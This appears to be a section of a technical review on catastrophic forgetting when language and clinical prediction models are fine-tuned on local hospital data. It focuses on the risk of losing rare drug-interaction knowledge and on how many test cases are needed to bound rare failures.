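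The time until a model stopped using the deleted expansions was proportional to 1/(learning rate), and the time until it could no longer interpret them was proportional to 1/(learning rate)². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. Luo and colleagues explain that suppression comes from a steady push on the weights in one direction, whereas the slower loss of interpretation comes from random differences between batches of examples, which gradually move the weights away from where they were.

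A similar pattern appeared in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 training steps, but its internal handling of French deteriorated only after about 100. When French returned to the training data before that point, the model recovered it immediately. After that point, it relearned French much more slowly. In larger models that write computer code, this delay between the change in output and the internal deterioration appeared only in some cases. A hospital that trains on 100,000 prescriptions in batches of 32 takes more than 3,000 steps in a single pass. Step counts from a small bilingual model do not transfer directly to a clinical one, but a hospital cannot assume that its training ends before it starts to overwrite what the model learned earlier.

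In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) used LoRA add-ons of different sizes to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on either instructions or recent news articles. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the next words the original model would choose in Wikipedia passages. Forgetting increased with the number of trained weights and the number of steps, and it rose almost in a straight line as the loss on the new data fell. Stopping early or using a smaller add-on reduced forgetting only by making the model learn less.

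The same paper shows how an overall score can hide forgetting. The original model scored 54.1% on a multiple-choice reasoning test and the fine-tuned one scored 52.0%, but the two gave the same answer to only 67.2% of the questions. Gains on some questions offset most of the losses on others, which could also happen with drug interactions.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give a more specific account of the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first tested which facts a model could already answer. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 of those facts and 8,000 that it had always got wrong, and measured its accuracy on other known facts that they had kept out of training. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about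 96%.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the model forgot because it lacked the capacity to store more facts. They taught it invented facts about entities with realistic names, such as a fictitious city, or with names made of random characters. Forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts when the names were realistic, but almost none occurred with random names, even after a million new facts. The model seems to forget an old fact when a new one uses the same internal representations.

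A hospital's prescriptions overlap heavily with what a general model has learned about the same drugs. Examples of other antibiotics given safely with methotrexate may therefore disturb what the model has learned about trimethoprim. This is an extrapolation, because Kaplan and colleagues studied isolated facts, such as which country a city is in. The effect also depends on how much new information the hospital's data contain. If the model mostly learns the format of an answer from them, the results suggest little forgetting. Local product names and protocols are new information, so training on them could cause more.

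One remedy, self-distillation, penalises the model for moving away from the output of an earlier copy of itself. It cut the drop in accuracy on old facts to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between words, also protected old facts, but the model then learned almost no new ones. In a more realistic test with 15,000 general instructions, ordinary fine-tuning left factual accuracy 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started.

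The learning rate matters as well. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that under standard mathematical assumptions the forgetting caused by one training step cannot exceed

C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L,

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the model. Forgetting here means the rise in loss on old tasks. A batch with a high loss produces a large change in the weights, and a large change can do more damage to old abilities. With small learning rates, the first term dominates, so a batch with a loss of 4 can cause up to four times as much forgetting as one with a loss of 0.25. The formula gives a ceiling, and actual forgetting may be far below it.

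Prashant and colleagues therefore make the learning rate proportional to 1/√L, so that training starts slowly and speeds up as the model fits the new data. They compared this schedule with other methods by teaching two models facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows accuracy on questions about these authors and the average change in score, in percentage points, on four general tests.

| | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general tests |
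|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Loss-adaptive schedule | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The first four rows show Kalajdzievski's trade-off between learning and forgetting, but the last does not, so the trade-off seems to apply to conventional methods rather than being a fixed limit. LoRA helped only a little, and Kaplan and colleagues also found that its results were close to those of standard fine-tuning. The general tests measure common sense, broad knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, not knowledge of particular drug interactions.

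### Are rare facts lost first?

A fact can be rare in a model's pretraining text, in the hospital's records, or in both. The combination of methotrexate and trimethoprim is rare on the wards but well covered in prescribing guides. Whether fine-tuning makes a model more likely to lose rare facts than common ones depends on where those facts are rare.

The most relevant experiment concerns rarity in the fine-tuning data. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used LoRA to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the codes for 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, and left another 400 terms out of training. Before training, the model gave the right code for 43 of the 800 terms. During 20 passes through the data, it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once. At any given point, it was about 90% less likely to start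 getting a term wrong if that term was in the training data (95% confidence interval 68% to 97%).

The effect of popularity in the biomedical literature was less clear. Terms whose codes appeared more often in published articles seemed to be lost at a lower rate, but with only 43 terms the difference could be due to chance. The study also counted a fact as lost after a single wrong answer, so some of the 24 lost facts may have been answered correctly later. Even so, the result suggests that being well known does little to protect a fact that the fine-tuning data never mention.

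In theory, facts that are rare in pretraining may be more fragile. A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features overlap. Badhe and colleagues describe research suggesting that frequent patterns overlap least and rare facts overlap most, so changes to common patterns disturb rare facts more easily. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), researchers deleted the components of a model's weights to which its loss was least sensitive. Facts of a common type, such as a country's largest city, survived better than facts of rarer types. However, the researchers ranked the types by a proxy for frequency, and deleting components is not the same as fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the possibility that some rare facts appear only early in pretraining and that later text then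 overwrites them.

Models can also forget common facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model with a billion weights during pretraining and checked its knowledge every 20,000 steps. Between checks, the model forgot about 5% of facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in that interval and learned 8% of facts that had appeared ten times or fewer. The paper concludes that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets.

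*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports mixed results from continued pretraining on updated facts. Frequency was the best predictor of whether a model learned and kept a fact. But models soon forgot the facts they learned about common subjects, and they barely learned many facts about rare ones. In one long run, factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though the loss on the new text kept improving or stayed level.

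Repetition may matter more than either kind of rarity. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that models forget a fact according to a power law in the number of training steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. With smaller batches, a fact had to appear more often for the model to retain it. Local fine-tuning usually uses far smaller batches than pretraining, and a dangerous drug pair missing from the hospital's records is never repeated during fine-tuning.

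### Learned silence

Clinical notes mostly record what doctors did. A doctor who knows that a patient takes methotrexate may choose a different antibiotic to avoid an interaction and write down only its name and dose. The dangerous combination then never appears in the records, and the warning may not either, because nobody needs to explain an order they never placed. When a pharmacist stops an order, they may explain why by phone or in a separate system whose data the hospital does not export.

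A model that learns to write notes or treatment plans from such text may learn not to raise interactions. Suppose doctors mention the interaction in 1 of every 200 notes about a patient on methotrexate who needs an antibiotic. A model that imitates these notes perfectly will also mention it in 1 of 200 plans. This model would have a lower loss, as usually measured, than one that mentioned the danger every time. The derivation above applies to each next word, so warning words that never appear in the notes lose probability in every example.

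Learned silence is a hypothesised form of suppression in which the model still recognises the danger when asked but no longer brings it up. The closest evidence is Luo and colleagues' experiment, in which a model stopped producing the deleted expansions because they were missing from its fine-tuning data, although nothing in its training explicitly penalised them. It could still interpret them afterwards. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises a related conclusion by Kotha and colleagues, that fine-tuning biases which task a model infers from a prompt but does not erase the ability itself. A model fine-tuned on notes might likewise treat every prompt about a patient as a request for another typical note.

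There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Some notes do contain warnings, such as "avoid ibuprofen", and pharmacists' notes contain many. The hypothesis also mainly concerns models that write free text, because a checker that receives a medication list and must answer "Yes" or "No" can't skip the question. Unprompted warnings may have been unreliable even before fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues' simulated consultations suggest.

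A hospital could test for learned silence by giving the model the same dangerous cases before and after fine-tuning, once with a direct question about interactions and once with a request for a treatment plan. If the model flags 90% of the cases before and 88% after when asked directly, but its unprompted warnings drop from 60% to 15%, it has kept the knowledge but volunteers it less often. If both rates drop sharply, there is a different problem. To test whether the warnings missing from the notes are the cause, the hospital could fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the same notes, with a sentence about the interaction added wherever a doctor had avoided one.

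### Finding out what happened to a lost interaction

When an adapted model misses a dangerous drug pair, evaluators should run the same case on the general model before blaming fine-tuning. If the general model also misses the pair, fine-tuning did not cause the failure. With LoRA, this comparison only requires switching off the added weights. In Bui and colleagues' results, fine-tuning did not reduce performance on categories that the detectors had never learned in pretraining, so including those categories in a test would have made the damage look smaller.

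A general model may know a fact even if it answers wrongly when asked once. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked their model for each code 50 times, with some randomness allowed in its answers, and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was right. In a second vocabulary, which covers symptoms and signs of disease, the model went on to learn 98% of the latent facts and 70% of the others. Repeating a yes-or-no question will produce some correct answers by luck, so the hospital should ask the model to name the interaction or its mechanism.

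If the general model flags methotrexate with trimethoprim and the adapted model does not, the hospital can compare the adapted model's score for that pair with its scores for methotrexate paired with several antibiotics that are safe with it. If the dangerous pair still scores clearly higher, the model can still distinguish it, but the score is too low to trigger an alert. If it scores no higher, the model may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may no longer affect its output.

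Relearning speed can help distinguish between those possibilities, as it did for French in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The hospital can briefly retrain a copy of the model on some of the lost interactions and test it on others, since testing the same pairs would only show that the model can memorise them. If the model recovers the pairs it wasn't retrained on almost at once, fine-tuning had suppressed them. The method needs a group of lost pairs, and the answer may be mixed, since the detectors in Bui and colleagues' study lost most of their ability to name objects and some of their ability to locate them.

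The right repair depends on whether fine-tuning weakened something the model knew or the model never knew it. In *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026), a study of models that label each part of an image, scaling back the change made by fine-tuning restored much of the lost performance without new labels or retraining. Adding information that the original features lacked required labelled examples. Even labelled examples may not be enough for very rare facts. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) found fine-tuning inefficient for the rarest biomedical terms and suggests that it works best for facts a model already partly knows. For an interaction that a general model never learned, a database lookup is therefore likely to be more dependable than fine-tuning.

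| Knowledge of the pair | General model | Adapted model | Brief retraining on other lost pairs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Flags it | Misses it, but scores it above similar harmless pairs or flags it when asked directly | Brings it back almost at once | Recalibrate the scores, or ask about interactions with every order |
| Overwritten | Flags it | Misses it and scores it no higher than harmless pairs | Brings it back slowly or not at all | Go back to the general model's weights, or retrain with examples of the pair |
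| Never present | Misses it, even over many repeated answers | Misses it | Does not help | Look the pair up in an interaction database, or train on many varied examples |

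## What hospitals have measured after adapting a general model

Studies from Canada, the United States, Britain and Pakistan mostly found that training on local records improves a model's predictions for local patients. They usually measured common outcomes, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. None of the studies below measured how many rare severe interactions a model detected before and after fine-tuning on one hospital's data, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

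### Three ways hospital data differ

Let x be a patient's record and y the outcome that a model should predict. A hospital's data then follow

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) is how common such a record is and P(y | x) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with that record. Distribution shift can involve different patients, a different frequency of the outcome, or a different relation between the record and the outcome.

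*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) adapted one model to two hospitals with very different patients. The median age was 7 at The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and 56 in MIMIC-IV, a research dataset from a Boston hospital. Training data drawn mostly from adults will include few records like those at SickKids, even if the same record would mean the same thing in both places.

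The frequency of an outcome can differ between hospitals even if the patients who have it look alike. In the same study, 3.6% of the Boston patients died in hospital, compared with 0.6% in Toronto, while 30-day readmission rates were 0.6% in Boston and 6.0% in Toronto. A developer can correct for such differences without retraining by adjusting the odds as described earlier. Guo and colleagues made this kind of adjustment after training on equal numbers of patients with and without an outcome. For an outcome that affects 0.6% of patients, it lowers a prediction of 90% to about 5%.

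Differences between hospitals in how the record relates to the outcome are harder to correct. Doctors often order a blood test for lactate when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. An order for the test is a strong warning sign at a hospital where doctors order it only when they suspect sepsis, but it means little at one where the emergency department orders it for nearly everyone.

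Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found signs that doctors' existing suspicions improved a sepsis model's performance. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Excluding predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures caused no such drop. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 with the lactate filter, so the filter probably also changed the mix of patients.

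Drug interactions have the same pharmacology everywhere, so the danger to a patient of a given age, dose and kidney function should hardly depend on the hospital. But hospitals differ in how often a dangerous pair of drugs appears and how their staff respond to it. If one hospital's pharmacists stop every such order and another's allow it with regular blood tests, the same prescription gets opposite labels. Fine-tuning fits a model to all of these differences, including those unrelated to the danger to the patient.

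### The Epic sepsis model

One sepsis model shows why hospitals want to adapt models. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it with the same fixed weights. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUROCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools in general had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside tests than in the company's own.

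In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each hospital can train on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the new one. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At an alert threshold that gave 60% recall, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

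It is unclear how much of this gain came from local training. Epic had also replaced the original formula with a model built from decision trees and tried to fix other weaknesses, such as the old version's use of antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Wong and colleagues had no version of the new model without local training for comparison.

After local training, hospitals also needed different score thresholds to reach the same recall. The threshold for 60% recall was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients with sepsis without any change to its model.

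The recall figure also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. The excluded patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as misses, Michigan's recall falls from 60% to about 42%.

Dutta and colleagues studied the new version at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital health system that had trained it on about 250,000 of its own visits. The overall AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 later visits, but 68% of these were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and their low risk was probably easy to recognise. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was only 0.75.

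Sepsis affected 2% to 7% of visits at the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Both studies broke their results down by groups such as age and sex, but sepsis is far too common to show how local training affects a model's predictions of an event that a hospital records once or never.

### A Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

Guo and colleagues come closer, because they tested the same model before and after adaptation and reported several uncommon outcomes separately. They started with CLMBR-T-base, a model with 141 million weights, trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next code in a patient's history. They continued this training on records from SickKids or MIMIC-IV, then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its output for each of eight outcomes.

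Adaptation raised the average AUROC from 0.880 to 0.901 at SickKids and from 0.828 to 0.848 in MIMIC-IV. With only 128 labelled patients per outcome, the adapted model matched the average AUROC of a conventional model trained on all the labelled data.

Six of the outcomes affected fewer than 1% of patients.

| Hospital data | Outcome | Patients affected | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
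| SickKids | Very low blood sodium | 92 (0.2%) | 0.925 | 0.957 |
| SickKids | Death in hospital | 216 (0.6%) | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| SickKids | Very high blood potassium | 352 (0.9%) | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| MIMIC-IV | Readmission within 30 days | 259 (0.6%) | 0.695 | 0.673 |
| MIMIC-IV | Very high blood potassium | 375 (0.9%) | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| MIMIC-IV | Very low blood sodium | 385 (0.9%) | 0.817 | 0.845 |

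Only predictions of readmission in MIMIC-IV got worse. Guo and colleagues also trained a model from scratch at each hospital and adapted it to the other, which adds 16 before-and-after comparisons. The only decline among these was in the MIMIC-IV model's AUROC for very low sodium, which fell from 0.936 to 0.890 when they adapted the model to SickKids. Both declines among the 32 comparisons were for the rarest outcome at the hospital where the model was tested.

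This pattern may still be due to chance. The test sets included 15% of patients, so they probably contained about 14 children with very low sodium and 39 readmitted adults. The confidence intervals before and after adaptation overlap widely, and both outcomes improved in the comparison that started from a different model.

The study also cannot show what happens when an outcome has no local examples, because Guo and colleagues trained each classifier on local data that included patients with the outcome. They mention forgetting as a possible problem of continued training, but tested the adapted models only on patients from Toronto and Boston, not Stanford.

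The Stanford model can use only the 65,536 codes that were most common in its original training data, and continued training on local data does not add more. As a result, even after that training, it processed 51% fewer events than a locally built model at SickKids and 31% fewer in MIMIC-IV. It also cannot learn about a drug whose code is missing from the list.

### Readmissions at four New York hospitals

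Fine-tuning on a single hospital's data is not always better than pooling data from several. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model with 109 million weights, trained on notes from four New York hospitals in one health system. They fine-tuned it to predict readmission within 30 days, using either all four hospitals' notes together or each hospital's notes alone. They tested each version on new patients from the following six months.

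| Hospital | Local training notes | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, local | Precision-recall area, pooled | Precision-recall area, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.297 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.207 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.144 | 0.156 |

The paper's summary reports that local fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74%. These are relative changes, and the range leaves out Hospital 1, where AUROC fell by 0.87%. The largest gain, at Hospital 4, moved the model from chance performance to slightly better than chance. At Hospitals 2 and 3, AUROC rose but the area under the precision-recall curve fell, so whether local training helped there depends on the measure.

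The choice of test patients mattered even more. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.709 at Hospital 4 on randomly chosen notes from the same years as the training data, but only 0.512 on the later patients. Adding similar notes from other hospitals to the training data for Hospitals 3 and 4 raised AUROC by about 0.04 on notes from the same period but lowered it on later ones, so a hospital that tested only on the training period would have concluded that the added notes helped.

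In one of the failed settings, keeping only notes that were extremely similar to the target hospital's accidentally removed every readmitted patient from the selected data, so the model could learn nothing about readmission. Between 10% and 15% of patients were readmitted at these hospitals, so even a common outcome can disappear if a developer filters the data too strictly.

### Moving an adapted model to another place

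A model that has adapted too closely to one hospital should do worse at others. *SurvivEHR* (Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tested this between two English regions. The researchers trained a model on 23 million patients in general practices across England, fine-tuned it on patients from either London or the North East, and tested each version in both regions. The outcomes, all within five years, were high blood pressure and heart disease or stroke in people with diabetes, and any new long-term condition from the age of 50.

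The table gives the concordance index, which resembles AUROC but also accounts for time. For any two patients who can be compared, the index is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for the one who has the event first or is the only one to have it.

| Outcome | Tested in London, tuned on London | Tested in London, tuned on North East | Tested in North East, tuned on London | Tested in North East, tuned on North East |
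|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.846 | 0.825 |
| Heart disease or stroke | 0.686 | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.650 |
| New long-term condition | 0.652 | 0.645 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

In the North East, the London version did at least as well as the local one. The London group was almost nine times as large, which may have mattered more than where the patients lived. The general model had also trained on patients from the whole country, so neither region was new to it.

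Starting from the national model usually beat training from scratch on one region's data. For high blood pressure in the North East, for example, the index was 0.825, compared with 0.524 from scratch. But the study did not report rare outcomes separately. It would also be a poor test for drug pairs, because the model sorts medicines into 81 classes, which are too broad to identify most individual drugs.

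Clinical notes seem to transfer less well than coded records. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) had clinicians label 200 notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan for *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*. They fine-tuned four small medical language models on either these notes or public American ones. One task was to find nine kinds of information about medicines, including drug names, doses and adverse drug events. The table shows the F1 score for BioMegatron, one of the four models.

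| Fine-tuned on | Tested on American notes | Tested on Pakistani notes |
|---|---|---|
| American notes | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| Pakistani notes | 0.684 | 0.915 |

On the American notes, the version tuned in Pakistan had a recall of 64%, compared with 96% for the version tuned on American notes. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, and the one tuned in Pakistan had never learned to label American notes, so its lower recall is not evidence of forgetting. The two teams of labellers may also have marked the same kind of phrase differently. To measure forgetting, the researchers would have had to fine-tune the American version on Pakistani notes and retest it on American ones.

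The local test set contained only about 60 notes. The main results average over all nine kinds of information, so they do not show how well the models found adverse drug events, which are probably among the rarer kinds.

Hasheminasab and colleagues also tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) without fine-tuning. On the simpler task of finding problems, tests and treatments in the Pakistani notes, it had an F1 score of 0.91, while the best locally tuned model had 0.83. On the nine-label task it scored 0.89, slightly below the best tuned model. So a larger general model may gain less from local training than a small medical one. GPT-3.5 is several years old, and newer general models might need even less adaptation.

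Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, reach a more favourable conclusion about local training. They trained a language model called Lang1 from scratch at NYU Langone Health in New York, using hospital notes and web text. They then fine-tuned it for five tasks: predicting readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay.

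After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 had an average AUROC of 0.852 on notes from 2024. A general model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.805 after LoRA fine-tuning on the same hospital's data. The best general model without fine-tuning, DeepSeek R1, reached 0.725. Before fine-tuning, Lang1 performed close to chance on these tasks.

The exception was predicting death in hospital, where DeepSeek R1 scored 0.942 without fine-tuning and Lang1 scored 0.959 with it. Jiang and colleagues suspect that published medical texts describe the warning signs of death well, but not insurance refusals. Published texts also describe known drug interactions well. If this explanation is right, a general model has less to gain from local data on interactions than from local data on readmissions or insurance, so the risk of forgetting matters more.

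Lang1 also worked on MIMIC-III, an older set of Boston records. When the researchers fine-tuned it on New York readmissions, its AUROC in Boston was only about 0.01 lower than when they fine-tuned it on Boston readmissions. Llama 3.2 1B, a small general model, did better in Boston after fine-tuning on New York data than on Boston data. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the New York dataset was larger, with about 604,000 labelled notes compared with about 53,000 in the Boston dataset.

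Even the rarest outcome in the New York data, death in hospital, had about 10,000 labeled notes, just under 2% of the total. Fine-tuning used only the first 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of each note, as in Rahman and colleagues' study, so a medication list further down would have been left out. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference when they gave general models the full notes without fine-tuning, but that test covered the same five tasks, none of which requires spotting two particular drugs.

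### Tasks outside the fine-tuning data

Most of these gains are on tasks for which the researchers had fine-tuned the models. *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025) compared language models fine-tuned on biomedical data with general ones on clinical tasks that the models' developers had probably not used in training. These tasks included answering published case challenges, summarising documents and assigning diagnosis codes.

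The biomedical models usually did worse than general ones, especially on tasks that did not directly test medical knowledge, and they were more likely to make things up. The gap was largest among small models. OpenBioLLM-8B answered 30% of the case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, answered 64.3%. Of two models with 70 billion weights, the biomedical one scored 66.4% on cases from the medical journal *JAMA* and the general one scored 65%, a negligible difference.

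These models learned from general biomedical data rather than one hospital's records, so the loss may be larger or smaller for a hospital's model. The fall from 64.3% to 30% could reflect a weaker ability to follow instructions as well as lost medical knowledge. Still, the comparison shows that extra medical training can make a model worse at medical tasks, and a hospital would not notice this if it tested only the task it had trained the model for.

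A study of pancreatic cancer comes closer to adapting a model for a rare event. *PANCDetect* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on insurance claims from about 250 million Americans, then fine-tuned it on records from the University of Michigan. At Michigan, the model's AUROC for predicting the cancer six months ahead rose from 0.711 before fine-tuning to 0.927 after.

This apparently large gain did not come from fine-tuning alone, because the researchers added laboratory results at the same time. Only about 0.14% of the Michigan patients had the cancer, but the researchers matched each cancer patient with five others, which raised the share of cancer cases in the data to about 17%. Michigan also had 8,257 patients with the cancer, far more examples than any hospital will have of a rare drug pair.

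### Why a better average doesn't settle the question

The studies support adapting a model to predict a common outcome among local patients when the hospital has plenty of examples. They also suggest that a larger pool of data from elsewhere can be as useful as local data. They do not show that an adapted model retains information about rare severe interactions, partly because most measured AUROC rather than recall.

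AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the score for "Yes" by 3 points on every prescription. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the probability for methotrexate with trimethoprim drops below the 50% alert threshold, as in the earlier example.

AUROC also changes little when a model ranks only a few dangerous prescriptions lower than before. It is the share of safe prescriptions that score below a dangerous one, averaged over all the dangerous ones. Suppose a test contains 50 dangerous prescriptions, and the two that combine methotrexate with trimethoprim scored above every safe one before fine-tuning. If they then fall to the middle of the safe ones, their shares drop from 1 to 0.5, and AUROC falls by 2 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.02. Guo and colleagues found an average gain of about the same size from adaptation, so an improvement on other prescriptions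 could hide the loss completely.

The best evidence for such a loss therefore still comes from outside hospitals. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned image models, which got much better at recognizing the classes in the new training data and much worse at recognizing classes missing from it. If the researchers had tested only the classes in the new data, as hospital studies usually do, they would have reported only the improvement.

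Researchers who have fine-tuned models on hospital records could directly measure the effect on drug interaction warnings without following new patients. Jiang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned several general language models on New York records. If they still have the models, they could test each one on the same severe interactions, with and without its local training, and count how many it flags each time.

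## How many test cases a rare failure requires

Suppose a hospital tests its adapted model on 10,000 new orders, 5 of which contain a severe interaction. A model that never raises an alert would still be 99.95% accurate. Its recall of zero would expose the failure, but recall measured on five cases is very imprecise. A model that misses 45% of severe interactions still has a 5% chance of catching all five (0.55⁵). And if a particular pair of drugs occurs in 1 of every 50,000 orders, there is an 82% chance that the test set doesn't contain it.

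### Subgroups hidden by an average

A model can perform well on average but fail on an unlabelled subgroup, a problem that *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls hidden stratification. One of the X-ray networks the researchers examined detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance, and the researchers measured recall for each type. Recall was 98.1% overall, but 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. These figures imply that cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases but more than half of the roughly 12 misses.

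A second network looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected patients doctors had already treated. An interaction checker could fail in the same way if it learned to recognise patients whose doctors had ordered extra blood tests. It would then do well on the carefully managed cases in the records and badly on those a doctor had overlooked.

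Rarity did not always explain poor performance. In X-rays of arms and legs, only 11% of the abnormal images showed metal implants, yet the network's AUROC on them was 0.98, compared with an average of 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal images. The signs of that disease are subtle, and the dataset's labels identified only 60% of cases.

The researchers also tried to find weak subgroups automatically, by clustering images that the network represented similarly. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax, since 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The clusters hardly differed on the arm and leg X-rays. The method considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so it could not have found a drug pair with two cases.

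*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging do not always match the patient data that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering can miss failures because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, and its features may therefore lack the difference that explains the errors. The important subgroups are easier to identify for drug interactions because an interaction database lists them in advance, and the remaining task is to find enough cases of each.

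### The rule of three

Let p be the share of dangerous cases that a model misses. If it is tested on n independent cases, the chance that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Drug companies use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also works within subgroups, such as one age group.

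To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of dangerous cases, a hospital therefore needs to test it on about 300 dangerous cases with no misses. With one miss, it needs about 470. Only dangerous cases count towards n. A test on 10,000 orders that contains five severe interactions has an n of 5, so the exact upper bound on the miss rate is 45% even if the model misses none of them.

Collecting 300 cases of the pair that occurs in 1 of 50,000 admissions takes 300 × 50,000 = 15 million admissions, which is 500 times the hypothetical hospital's 30,000. If pharmacists stop nine out of ten of these orders and the hospital exports only the drugs that nurses gave, collecting 300 cases takes 150 million admissions.

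A hospital needs more cases per pair if it wants 95% confidence that its bounds hold for all of 1,000 severe pairs at once. A simple correction allows each bound an error probability of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. Since −ln(0.00005) is 9.9, the bound for each pair becomes 9.9/n instead of 3/n. Each pair would then need almost 1,000 cases, or nearly a million in total. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds for a related problem, in which many different events are possible and a sample contains none of them.

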